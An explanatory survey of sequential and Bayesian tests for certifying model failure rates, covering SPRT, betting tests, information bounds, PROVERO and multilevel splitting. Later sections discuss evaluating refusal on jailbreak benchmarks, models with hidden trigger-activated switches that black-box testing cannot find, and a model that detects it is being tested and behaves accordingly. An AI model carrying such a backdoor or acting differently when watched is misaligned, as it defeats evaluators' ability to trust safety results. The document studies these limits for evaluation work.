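The *Bayes factor* avoids that problem by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. It is the probability of the results if p is on one side of the threshold, divided by their probability if p is on the other, with each probability averaged over the prior on that side. It equals 1 before the first query.

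Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, describe a sequential test of this kind for simulated systems. After each run, the tester computes

B = (prior odds of p > θ) · (posterior odds of p ≤ θ)

and passes the system if B exceeds a chosen number T, fails it if B is below 1/T, and otherwise runs another simulation. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) explains why a test should not simply pick the likelier side: the verdict is ambiguous when the factor is close to 1.

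Zuliani and colleagues tried the test on a model of a petrol engine's fuel controller with random sensor faults. They tested whether at least 90%, or at least 99%, of runs got through the first 100 seconds without the fuel flow stopping for a full second. With T = 1,000 and a uniform prior, the eight tests took between 2 and 1,626 simulations. Priors concentrated near the true rate cut the longest test to 1,463 simulations and another from 710 to 255. However, they obtained those priors by first estimating the rate for the same system, and the counts don't include the simulations used for that estimate.

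The test needs no margin, which Zuliani and colleagues present as an advantage over the SPRT. Wang and colleagues' tool, *SReach*, offers versions with and without a margin. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL** (2022) gives a version with separate limits for the two kinds of error.

### What the guarantee covers

Zuliani and colleagues prove that each error probability is at most 1/T, whatever the prior. Their proof is the same as the one for the SPRT, with the Bayes factor in place of the likelihood ratio. For a false pass, however, the bound applies to the error probability averaged over all rates above θ, weighted by the prior, not to the error probability at each rate.

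Their experiment shows how large the difference can be. With a uniform prior, a 99% requirement and T = 1,000, a system without failures passes after 239 runs, a count that also appears in their results. A system that fails in just over 1% of runs should not pass, but it produces 239 clean runs about 9% of the time, which is 90 times the stated limit of 0.1%. The probability of wrongly passing a system, averaged over the prior, stays below the limit because the prior puts most of its weight on failure rates far above 1%, and systems with such rates almost never produce 239 clean runs.

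A Bayes factor does limit the error at a particular rate if one hypothesis consists of that rate alone, because that hypothesis then has no other rates to average over. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes such a test, which compares a single rate with a uniform prior over all rates and stops when the factor reaches 3 or 1/3, or when the budget runs out. By Ville's inequality, it wrongly rejects the single rate at most a third of the time. The betting test with evenly spread stakes works the same way, because its wealth is the Bayes factor for a uniform prior on rates above θ against the single rate θ, which is the hardest acceptable rate to distinguish from bad ones. This protection makes the test somewhat slower. In Case A, with 30% ones and a bound of 100, the betting test stops after a little over 40 queries, and the test of Zuliani and colleagues stops after about 30.

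### Whether stopping early does harm

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that Bayesians may stop collecting data whenever they like. In his simulations, half the runs drew data from a bell curve with mean zero, and half from bell curves whose means were drawn from the prior. Each run stopped when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among runs that ended with the same odds, the ratio of runs where one hypothesis was true to runs where the other was true was about equal to those odds. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) discusses this property, called *calibration*, for any stopping rule, and notes that it requires a prior that doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Several standard default priors don't meet this requirement.

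De Heide and Grünwald (2017) make the opposing case in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They accept Rouder's result but object that it holds for parameters drawn from the prior, while most users choose a prior for convenience and wouldn't bet on it. If the data come from a fixed parameter value instead, calibration can fail under early stopping. They think only someone whose prior adequately represents their real beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule. They concede that, in some settings, a Bayes factor with early stopping can have better error rates than standard significance tests.

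Both sides are right about a threshold test with a limit of 1%. Suppose the tester uses a uniform prior, checks after every query, and passes the model when the posterior probability of exceeding the limit falls to 5%. Each point at which the model can pass then comes one query earlier than in the fixed-sample example of repeated looks. A model whose rate is exactly 1% again has about an 11% chance of passing by the fourth such point, and the chance keeps growing with more queries. Yet if the tester drew many models with rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, only about 5% of those that passed would exceed the limit, no matter when they passed. The 5% figure is reassuring only if the models under test resemble such a draw. If suppliers instead stop improving their models when the rate is just above 1%, every model that passes exceeds the limit.

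### Counting the prompts that clear a limit

An average rate over all requests can hide a few prompts on which a model usually misbehaves. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore estimate a separate rate for each prompt. They send the same prompt many times and score each answer 1 if the model behaves as wanted, for instance by refusing to help with a harmful request, and 0 otherwise. They use these scores to update a Beta distribution for that prompt's rate, then estimate how many prompts have a rate above a limit such as 0.95.

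If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt clears the limit, the expected number that clear it is the sum of the γ's, and the variance of that number is the sum of γ(1 − γ). Longjohn and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the next prompt to query:

- *round-robin* goes through the prompts in order;
- *greedy* picks the prompt whose next answer should reduce the variance most, taking the posterior mean as that prompt's rate;
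- *Thompson sampling* does the same with a rate drawn at random from each posterior.

They first simulated 100 prompts with a limit of 0.95 and Jeffreys priors, running each method 1,000 times in four situations:

| True rates | Comparison of the methods |
|---|---|
| All 100 almost exactly 1 | No difference, and all slow to reach the true count |
| All 100 almost exactly 0 | No difference, and all fast |
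| 50 almost exactly 1, 50 at 0.75 | Greedy fastest, then Thompson, then round-robin |
| 95 almost exactly 1, 5 at 0.93 | Similar speed, but round-robin's probability for the true count levels off while the others' keeps rising |

The first row needs many queries because each prompt's small chance of being below the threshold adds up across prompts. After 50 refusals in 50 attempts, the posterior probability that a prompt's refusal rate is below 0.95 is still 2.3%. For 100 such prompts, the probability that all of them are above 0.95 is only about 10% after 5,000 queries. Raising it to 95% would take nearly 120 answers per prompt.

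The tests on real models used four benchmarks, two of them added in an extended version of the study. The last column gives the share of queries that greedy saved in reaching the accuracy round-robin had with its full budget:

| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Limit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (which of two answers a judge prefers) | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 80 | 0.75 | 48% |
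| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0.95 | 0% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 0.9 | 47% |
| GAIA (questions that need web search) | GPT-5.4 nano | 27 | 0.9 | 40% |

Greedy saved nothing on JailbreakBench because the model refused nearly every prompt almost every time, so there was little reason to prefer one prompt to another. At limits of 0.8 or lower, however, Greedy saved between 54% and 84% on the same benchmark.

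"Accuracy" here means closeness to the posterior computed from all the stored answers, not to the true count. After ten answers per prompt, round-robin's average error was about three times greedy's on ALFWorld and 3.4 times on GAIA. When Longjohn and colleagues instead compared the estimates with a count of prompts whose observed rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.11. They note that this count is noisy because it uses only 20 answers per prompt. On these two benchmarks, then, greedy reaches the final Bayesian estimate sooner, but the results are weak evidence that it reaches the true count sooner.

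Repeated sampling revealed failures that a single answer per prompt had missed. When GPT-4o mini always chose its most probable next word, it refused 98 of the 100 harmful requests. Based on 50 randomly sampled answers to each request, the most probable number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94. Counting such requests directly in a larger set of answers gave 95.

The prior matters a great deal until each prompt has many answers. After five refusals in five attempts at a prompt, the uniform prior gives a 26% probability that the refusal rate is above 0.95, while the prior with a = b = 0.1 gives about 89%. Longjohn and colleagues repeated the analysis with five priors, from the uniform one to a = b = 0.1. On JailbreakBench, after an average of five answers per prompt, the average error in the estimated count differed between the best and worst priors by 60 prompts under round-robin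 and 70 under greedy.

Longjohn and colleagues also simulated scores from two language-model judges with known score distributions to check how often a 90% interval contained the correct count. With a generalisation of the Beta model, the intervals from greedy and Thompson sampling contained it in 98–100% of runs. With a model that assumed scores cluster around one value, coverage fell to 13–23% for a judge that often split its scores between the two extremes. Adaptive sampling made the error worse because it concentrated queries on the items that fitted the assumption least.

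### How much a clean result should change a tester's mind

Kaur's comparison of elevated with acceptable risk uses a prior with only two possible rates, p_u and p_s. After n independent prompts without a harmful answer, the factor that multiplies the odds of elevated risk is

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts and an acceptable rate of half the elevated one, the factors are:

| Elevated and acceptable rates | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
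|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result is strong evidence in the first row and almost no evidence in the third. The factor in the middle row is 0.77 partly because the two rates are close, but it would still be 0.59 if the comparison were with a model that never gives harmful answers.

Kaur calculates that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. But in the first row, both results favour the lower rate, so a clean result wouldn't cancel out a harmful answer. Both favour it because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520.

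How small the factor must be depends on the prior odds and on the cost of each error. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Deployment has the lower expected cost when the posterior odds of elevated risk are at most 1/L. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds O₀ times the factor, the clean result must bring the factor down to

τ = 1 / (L · O₀)

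For a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds that the risk is elevated, τ is 0.01. Under Kaur's formula, the regulator then needs 915 clean prompts to compare 1% with 0.5%, 9,204 to compare 0.1% with 0.05%, and 92,097 to compare 0.01% with 0.005%. If the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead, the number needed to compare 0.1% with 0.05% falls to about 4,800.

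The same reasoning gives the cut-off for a test based on a Beta posterior. If the harm from a wrong result depends only on which side of the threshold the property is on, the tester should pass the model when the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most 1/(1 + L), where a false pass is L times as bad as a false fail. A cut-off of 1% is therefore right for someone who considers a false pass 99 times as bad as a false fail.

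For very rare harms, Kaur recommends a search that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones, rather than more prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harmful answers, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.11. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, it would take five independent failures to multiply the odds by 0.13. A tester has to measure the success rate for unsafe models on a model known to be unsafe, and estimate the rate for safe models, which Kaur considers harder. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts send, because they choose each prompt based on earlier answers.

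## Proofs of how many queries any procedure needs

For the Case A model, with a true rate of 0.3, the tests described so far need from 39 queries on average to 1.96 million. Other proofs establish the minimum number of queries that any procedure needs. This minimum is high when the true rate is close to the threshold, when the property is very rare, or when test inputs almost never trigger the bad behaviour.

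### A margin or an endless run

For any δ smaller than one half, no test without a margin can always stop while passing models below θ and failing models above θ with each error probability at most δ.

For any number of queries N, the chance that the test has returned "fail" by query N is a finite sum of terms like pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, one for each sequence of results that leads to a fail. This chance is therefore continuous in the true rate p. Since it is at most δ at every rate below θ, it is at most δ at θ too. Likewise, the chance of a "pass" by query N is at most δ at every rate above θ, and therefore at θ. If the true rate is exactly θ, the test has stopped by query N with probability at most 2δ. This holds for every N, so the test runs forever with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 98% for δ = 0.01.

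Farrell gave the general form, 1 − α − β, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests* (1964) and showed that some test attains it exactly.

The requirement of Baluta and colleagues is even harder to meet without a margin, because a model exactly at θ must pass. The chance of a pass at θ would have to be at least 1 − δ, but by the smoothness argument it is at most δ. With a margin, the chance of a pass can fall gradually from 1 − δ at θ to δ at θ + η. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (2024) adds that a margin is justified in practice because choosing the right hypothesis usually matters little when the hypotheses are this close.

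### The information bound

The *relative entropy* between two rates p and q is the quantity D from the strongest Chernoff bound:

D(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It measures how much evidence one query gives against q, on average, when the true rate is p. Let q be the nearest rate that calls for the other verdict, which is θ for a model that should fail and θ + η for a model that should pass. Any test that meets the requirement then needs, on average, at least

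(1 − 2δ) · ln((1 − δ)/δ) / D(p, q)

queries.

Garivier and Kaufmann (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses*, prove a bound of this kind for normally distributed data, and the same two steps work for results of 0 or 1. First, the average evidence at stopping is the expected number of queries times D(p, q), by the result of Wald's that gave the SPRT's expected number of queries. Second, discarding information cannot increase the evidence, so the full record must contain at least as much evidence as the verdict alone. The verdict that is wrong at p has probability at most δ at p and at least 1 − δ at q. The evidence in the verdict is the relative entropy between these two probabilities, which is at least D(δ, 1 − δ), the numerator of the bound.

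For δ = 0.01 the numerator is 4.50. In Case A, D(0.3, 0.1) is 0.154, so no test can average fewer than about 29 queries. The bound at other rates, with Case A's threshold and margin, is:

| True rate | Nearest rate with the other verdict | Lowest possible average | PROVERO's most common stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 42 | 152 |
| 0.09 | 0.101 | 6,500 | 57,600 |
| 0.1 (θ) | 0.101 | 815,000 | 14.9 million |
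| 0.11 | 0.1 | 8,300 | 4.1 million |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 29 | 2,395 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 189 |

The SPRT's average at the threshold is also 815,000, so it cannot be improved there. At p = 0.3, the betting test with evenly spread stakes is within about a third of the bound. PROVERO is much further from the bound, especially at p = 0.11. In Case B, any test needs at least 4,092 queries on average when the model never fails. The clean-sheet test takes 4,185, so no other design could reduce the number of queries by more than about 2%.

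Tests often use more queries than the bound because they are more accurate than they need to be. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* measures the sources of extra queries on published data and finds that this excess accuracy is usually the largest source for Wald's SPRT. In Case B, for a model at θ + η, the bound is about 2,750 queries and the SPRT takes 3,350, but it wrongly fails good models only 0.44% of the time instead of the permitted 1%. With the SPRT's actual error rates in the numerator, the bound rises to about 3,240.

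When p and q are close, D(p, q) is roughly (p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)), so halving the gap quadruples the number of queries needed. At p = 0.11 the bound is 8,300 queries, and at p = 0.105 it is about 33,000.

Inside the margin either verdict is acceptable, so the two-step proof gives no bound. Garivier and Kaufmann prove a bound that holds only in the limit as δ approaches zero. The test has to rule out just one edge of the margin, and the farther edge is easier, so the number of queries needed approaches ln(1/δ) divided by the relative entropy to that edge. In the middle of Case A's margin, this formula gives 3.3 million queries, but the exact fixed-sample test needs only 1.96 million at δ = 0.01, so the formula is not a true minimum at ordinary error levels.

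### The extra cost of having no margin

A test without a margin must cope with every gap, however small, without knowing which gap it faces. Farrell proved that this adds a slowly growing factor. For rates arbitrarily close to θ, the expected number of queries is at least about

2(1 − 2δ) · θ(1 − θ) · ln ln(1/gap) / gap²

where the gap is the distance between p and θ. *A nonasymptotic law of iterated logarithm for general M-estimators* (2019) restates the theorem for bell-curve data with variance 1, where the constant becomes 2 − 4δ.

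Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, extend the result to much more general data. Their proof considers a series of models whose gaps shrink by a constant factor, say 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. The test must fail all of them, but at very different times, because each model needs about 100 times as many queries as the one before. A model exactly at the threshold can produce similar results by chance. The probability that it fails in the time window belonging to a given model is at least

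¼ · exp(−2 · E[N] · D)

where E[N] is the expected number of queries for that model and D is the relative entropy between its rate and θ. If the windows are far enough apart not to overlap, these probabilities add up, and their total must stay within δ. If E[N] were a fixed multiple of 1/D, every window would contribute the same amount, and infinitely many windows would exceed any limit. The product of E[N] and D must therefore grow as the gap shrinks, and growth in proportion to ln ln(1/gap) is enough.

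The extra factor, ln ln(1/gap), hardly matters in practice. Close to the threshold, Farrell's formula is the information bound with ln((1 − δ)/δ) replaced by this factor. For δ = 0.01, ln((1 − δ)/δ) is 4.6, and ln ln(1/gap) doesn't reach 4.6 until the gap is about 10⁻⁴³. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) similarly concludes that, in tests with a margin, the tester can make the margin extremely small while keeping the required evidence at a practical level. Models near the threshold need many queries because of the factor 1/gap².

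The extra ln ln factor can disappear if the tester learns the gap from another source. Agrawal and colleagues construct a set of problems in which the first observation identifies the two distributions to compare. The tester can then use a likelihood ratio designed for that pair, and the number of queries needed no longer includes the factor.

### Choosing which inputs to query

So far every query has been a random draw from the input distribution. A tester who can choose inputs may do better if the inputs fall into recognisable groups with different failure rates. The total evidence is then the sum, over groups, of each group's expected number of queries times its relative entropy. *Instance-dependent sequential limits* proves this identity for any adaptive choice of inputs.

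Suppose half of all requests are in English and half are in other languages. A model that never fails in English but fails on 60% of the others has an overall failure rate of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, a model that never fails in English and fails on 20% of the others would have to pass. English requests don't help distinguish these two models, while each request in another language contributes D(0.6, 0.2) = 0.38. Testing only in other languages therefore lowers the bound from 29 queries to 12, and an adaptive tester can learn from early results which requests to concentrate on.

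The tester must know each group's share of the traffic to turn group rates into an overall rate. If the tester can't tell from the inputs where failures are more common, the choice of input makes no difference. Even with useful groups, the chance of each verdict still varies smoothly with the failure rates, so a test without a margin may never stop, and the number of queries needed near the threshold usually still grows as 1/gap².

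### Rare events

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion runs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use the rule of three to calculate that this takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. At the speed of the large image classifier in the PROVERO paper, those runs would take about 6.7 years.

No test that relies only on random queries can certify a perfect model in fewer queries than the clean-sheet test while giving the same guarantee. If a test always certifies a perfect model within N queries, it must also certify a bad model whose first N results are all zeros, because the tester sees the same results from both. To keep the chance of this within the limit the guarantee sets, N must be at least the number of clean runs the clean-sheet test requires.

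Kaur instead fixes the number of prompts and asks which rates are too low to test. If the judge flags none of the answers to 100,000 independent prompts, the odds of a rate p against a rate of p/2 fall by less than half when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also counts borderline answers, can raise a category's rate enough to test it. To draw a conclusion about seriously harmful answers, however, the tester must also know how much more often unsafe models give borderline ones.

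Choosing queries adaptively does not help a tester who has no idea where the failures are, because every untried input is equally likely to fail. It can help when failures develop in stages, and some methods use these stages to make rare events more frequent.

### Proving most inputs safe and sampling the rest

Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of runs by using the program's source code. Their tool, DiSE, divides the possible inputs into regions according to the program's branches. For each region, it uses a *solver*, a program that decides logical formulas, to check whether every input must follow the same path and have the same outcome. DiSE continues sampling only in the regions where the solver cannot prove this.

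In one example, small inputs are much more common than large ones. One call to the solver proves that the program always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of the distribution. Above 50, the result depends on a condition too complicated for the solver, so DiSE samples only from the remaining 0.57%. A draw from that region is about 175 times as likely to be useful as a draw from all inputs.

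Let w be the share of inputs that the proof leaves open. The overall failure rate is w times the failure rate among those inputs, so certifying an overall limit L takes about 3w/L clean runs:

| Share left open (w) | Clean runs for a limit of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
| 10⁻³ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ or less | none |

These figures are calculations, not experimental results. DiSE itself needs somewhat more runs, because it uses a confidence sequence in each region and divides δ among the regions. The half-width of its interval is the statistical uncertainty in the sampled regions plus the total share of any regions that DiSE has neither sampled nor settled.

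Proof can also avoid the extra queries that sampling needs when a probability is close to the threshold. In one experiment, Ray and Thakkar used a small program that flagged loads of 5,000 or more, which occurred with probability of about 0.67%. They compared this probability with thresholds at various distances from it. DiSE reached a verdict after about 520 runs at every distance, while plain sampling had reached none after 200,000 runs when the gap was 0.0005 or less. At a gap of 0.0005, the information bound for random sampling is about 140,000 queries with δ = 0.05. DiSE can do better because its solver supplies information that the queries do not.

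DiSE did better than plain sampling on 64 of 126 programs from a software verification competition and worse on the other 62. It gave an exact answer for 59 programs, which sampling can never do, but its median half-width was 0.003, compared with 0.0005 for sampling. In a separate experiment, plain sampling was more efficient once the event's probability exceeded about 1%.

The method needs source code and a known input distribution, so it isn't a black-box test. The current tool handles only deterministic programs with integer arithmetic. Of the 601 programs in the original collection, Ray and Thakkar excluded 158 for using features such as pointers or floating-point numbers, which neural networks normally rely on. The certificate's accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the assumed input distribution. If the open region receives twice the assumed share of inputs, the limit on the failure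 rate doubles.

A customer could sometimes use the same arithmetic without seeing inside the model. Suppose the customer's own software provably answers 99.9% of requests with fixed, harmless text and passes the rest to the model. Then w is 0.001 for the complete service, and the customer can sample just the requests that reach the model.

### Behaviour that test inputs almost never trigger

Failures that are rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models in which certain inputs, called *triggers*, turn on a hidden switch. Let t be the probability that a test input is a trigger, and u the probability that an input in use is one. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers test almost entirely in dry weather and sell to a customer in a snowy region.

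The main assumption is that the unsafe model gives exactly the same outputs as a safe one on every input that isn't a trigger. Let g be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *passive* tester draws n inputs at random from the test distribution and then estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error of this estimate is at least

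(u · g / 4) · (1 − t)ⁿ

The last factor is the probability that no test input is a trigger. In that case, the two models produce the same results, but their average harm in use differs by at least u · g, so no single estimate can be close to both values. If n · t is at most 1/6, the error is at least 5/24 of u · g. A more careful calculation replaces the 4 in the formula with a 2, which doubles the lower bound on the error.

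Suppose t is 1 in a million, the tester makes 10,000 queries, 10% of inputs in use are triggers, and the model causes maximum harm on every trigger and none elsewhere. The formula then gives an expected error of at least 2.5 percentage points. A threshold test that passes the safe model 99% of the time also passes the unsafe one at least 98% of the time, because the test inputs include a trigger in only 1% of runs. The test's δ still holds for the test distribution, but not for the inputs the model receives in use.

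An *adaptive* tester may query any input and choose each one in light of earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava picks the triggers at random, in such a way that each new input has probability t of being one, whatever the tester has already seen. The chance of finding a trigger in n queries is then at most n · t, and the expected error for some model is at least

(t · g / 4) · (1 − n · t)

This bound is much weaker because it contains t instead of u. Triggers scattered at random also make up, on average, a share t of inputs in use, so they cause little harm there. In the example above, the bound is only about one in four million. The proof also requires inputs in use to be spread over far more possibilities than the tester can query, because a tester who had tried every input that occurs in use would know the risk exactly.

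For triggers that are rare in testing but common in use, Srivastava instead argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models misbehave on every input in use, yet no tester with realistic computing power can discover this by querying them.

These are worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models have such switches. They also strictly require identical behaviour on inputs without triggers. An extension to triggers that are harder to recognise doesn't settle how much this requirement matters, because its statement assumes a minimum difference in outputs while its proof needs a maximum.

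Adaptive choice of queries can help a great deal when triggers are guessable or leave traces. A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Suppose instead that a trigger is three particular words in order, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. If the output changes only when all three are right, the tester may have to try up to a trillion combinations. If the output changes slightly whenever one word is right, the tester can find the words one at a time in at most 30,000 queries. Kaur does not settle how well adaptive methods work for rare harms in general, and adds that if a model detects that it is being tested and follows one policy for the whole test, all its answers reflect that single choice, so more queries may add little information.

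Srivastava proposes inspecting the model's internals to get around the limits, using a *probe* that detects the hidden switch. He calculates that to estimate the average harm to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, a tester with even a perfect probe would need about 39,500 inputs from use and as many from testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, a black-box tester who could score the model's outputs on inputs from use would need only 738 of them. Much of the benefit in this calculation therefore comes from having inputs from use, though the comparison doesn't show that a probe is inefficient, because the 39,500 comes from a loose bound.

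## Experiments on image classifiers and controllers

PROVERO's published experiments show how many queries a threshold test used in practice and how far that was from the minimum. In 2020 Baluta and colleagues ran the algorithm on 38 image classifiers, which are small by current standards. Thirty-three recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and have about 3,000 to 90,000 hidden units. The other five classify photographs from the ImageNet collection and have 15 million to 50 million hidden units.

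Each run tested one image that the network classified correctly. Each query added a random disturbance of limited size to the image, and the property was 1 if the label changed. The true rate p is the share of disturbed copies that the network gets wrong, which Baluta and colleagues call the *adversarial density*. They began with 100 images per network and used 11 disturbance sizes for the digits, from 0.01 to 0.25 per pixel, and four for the photographs. This gave 36,971 combinations of network, image and size.

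PROVERO returned a verdict on more than 95% of the digit cases and more than 98% of the photograph cases. Baluta and colleagues don't explain why the rest were undecided. The published algorithm always ends in a pass or a fail, and every digit run finished within the time limit, so the cause is probably a detail of the implementation.

ERAN, a formal verifier that tries to prove that no disturbance of a given size changes the label, was compared with PROVERO. ERAN timed out on all five photograph networks. On the digits, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once the disturbance exceeded 0.05, probably because it computes a region containing every possible output, and this region becomes too large to exclude a wrong label. Whenever ERAN proved an image safe, PROVERO passed it. This agreement checks the code but not PROVERO's accuracy, because if no disturbance changes the label,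 every query returns 0 and the algorithm can only pass.

Formal verifiers have since improved, but a similar gap remains. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) evaluates how well keypoint detectors, which are networks that locate marked points on an object, work when part of the image is hidden. With the loosest limit on location error, the verifier proved 99.5% of cases safe, and testing found no violation in any case. With the tightest limit, the verifier proved 10.3% safe and testing found no violation in 88.7%, which leaves 78% of cases with neither a proof nor a known violation. For segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses probabilistic guarantees where deterministic methods are intractable.

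### Density and the nearest failing input

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes worst-case robustness, which is whether any nearby input causes a failure, from the probability that a random disturbance causes one. PROVERO tests only the second, so Baluta and colleagues checked whether the two are related. For each image, they searched for the largest disturbance at which PROVERO still passes the network with θ = η = 0.001, and compared its size with that of the smallest successful disturbance found by two attacks, PGD and C&W, which both use the network's internals.

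Over 25 images per network, the average correlation was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W. For single networks it ranged from 0.39 to 0.99. Within a network, images that random perturbations rarely cause to be misclassified also tend to be hard to attack. Baluta and colleagues suggest using the measure to compare networks, but these correlations were computed only across images within each network.

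The two sizes can also be highly correlated and still differ greatly. In a linear classifier that gives equal weight to all 784 pixels of a digit image, random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker can push every pixel in the harmful direction. The density therefore reaches 1 in 1,000 only when the random disturbance is about 16 times as large as the smallest one the attacker needs. The two sizes are exactly proportional from image to image, so their correlation is 1, but a classifier can pass the test at one size and still fail on an input disturbed by about a sixteenth as much.

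A classifier whose nearest failing input is farther away than another's can still have a higher density of failing inputs. Baluta and colleagues sketch two such classifiers, and the one with the higher density is the worse choice for randomised smoothing.

The PROVERO paper also tests PixelDP, a network that adds random noise to its own calculations as a defence and guarantees a disturbance size below which no attack succeeds. PROVERO still passed the network at five times that size, with the threshold θ and the margin η both set to 0.01. The paper describes the density of adversarial inputs at that size as below 1%, but a pass with these settings only rules out densities above 2%. The pass doesn't extend PixelDP's guarantee to larger disturbances.

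### The reported savings

Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO used 27, 74 or 687 times fewer queries than estimation, depending on the settings. Their baseline is 12 ln(1/δ)/η², the loosest of the fixed-sample formulas. The next table adds two stronger baselines and uses δ = 0.01 throughout. A full PROVERO run goes through every test on its list.

| θ | η | Baseline | PROVERO, full run | Exact fixed sample | SPRT, no failures |
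|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 55 million | 83,121 | about 10,550 | 4,593 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 55 million | 177,452 | about 31,600 | 4,589 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 553,000 | 20,753 | about 3,100 | 453 |

As in Case B, most runs with the settings in the third row were full or nearly full, since the factor of 27 implies an average of about 20,500 queries. An exact fixed-sample test would therefore have needed between a fifth and an eighth as many queries as PROVERO. The factors of 27 and 687 are calculated correctly, but a tester could have made a much larger saving with a binomial calculation that had long been available.

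The factor of 74 seems too low, even against the weak baseline. It corresponds to an average of about 740,000 queries for the photograph networks, four times the maximum for a single run. The reported averages are consistent with being totals over all four disturbance sizes and two settings of θ and η. If so, one run at θ = η = 0.001 takes about 165,000 queries, over 300 times fewer than the baseline.

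### All procedures on the two standard cases

For Case A, the figures below are averages at p = 0.3; for Case B, they are the number of queries needed to pass a model that never fails.

| Procedure | Case A | Case B | Keeps both errors within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation baseline | 55 million | 55 million | yes |
| Hoeffding | 9.2 million | 9.2 million | yes |
| Chernoff bound with D | 3.3 million | 16,500 | yes |
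| Exact fixed sample | 1.96 million | 10,550 | yes |
| PROVERO | 3,400 | 83,121 | yes, despite the gap in its proof |
| SPRT | 2,080 | 4,593 | yes, to within 0.01 points |
| SPRT with a maximum length | 2,400 | 5,296 | yes |
| Closed-form confidence sequence | 112 | 4.3 million | yes |
| Betting, stakes spread evenly | 39 | 5,900 | yes |
| Bayes factor of 100, uniform prior | 30 | 99 | only on average over the prior |
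| Clean sheet | – | 4,185 | false passes only |
| Lowest possible average | 29 | 4,092 | |

The Bayes factor test falls below the minimum in Case B because its guarantee is weaker.

Among the tests that limit both types of error, betting is by far the fastest in Case A but needs about 1,300 more queries than the SPRT in Case B. The ranking depends on the true rate, and the SPRT is faster than betting when that rate is close to the threshold.

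### Multilevel splitting

All these procedures reduce a query to 0 or 1, so they need long runs to rule out rare failures. Many classifiers also return confidence scores, which show how near an output came to failing. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use such scores to estimate very small failure rates by *multilevel splitting*, a technique from the physics of the 1950s. A score of zero or more means failure, and the method works as follows:

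1. Draw N random inputs and score them.
2. Set a level that only the highest-scoring tenth of the inputs reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
4. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes its score below the level. This spreads the copies out over the region above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

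Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes nine rounds, because each round divides the probability by ten. If no input can fail, the level never reaches zero, so the tester stops once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and reports a rate of zero.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling, with 10 billion draws per property, missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical run took 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling, but plain sampling used all 10 billion draws even for common violations that a few thousand would have revealed.

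On larger image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. The method also showed that training a digit classifier to resist disturbances of up to 0.1 per pixel began to reduce its resistance to disturbances of 0.3 after about 20 passes through the data.

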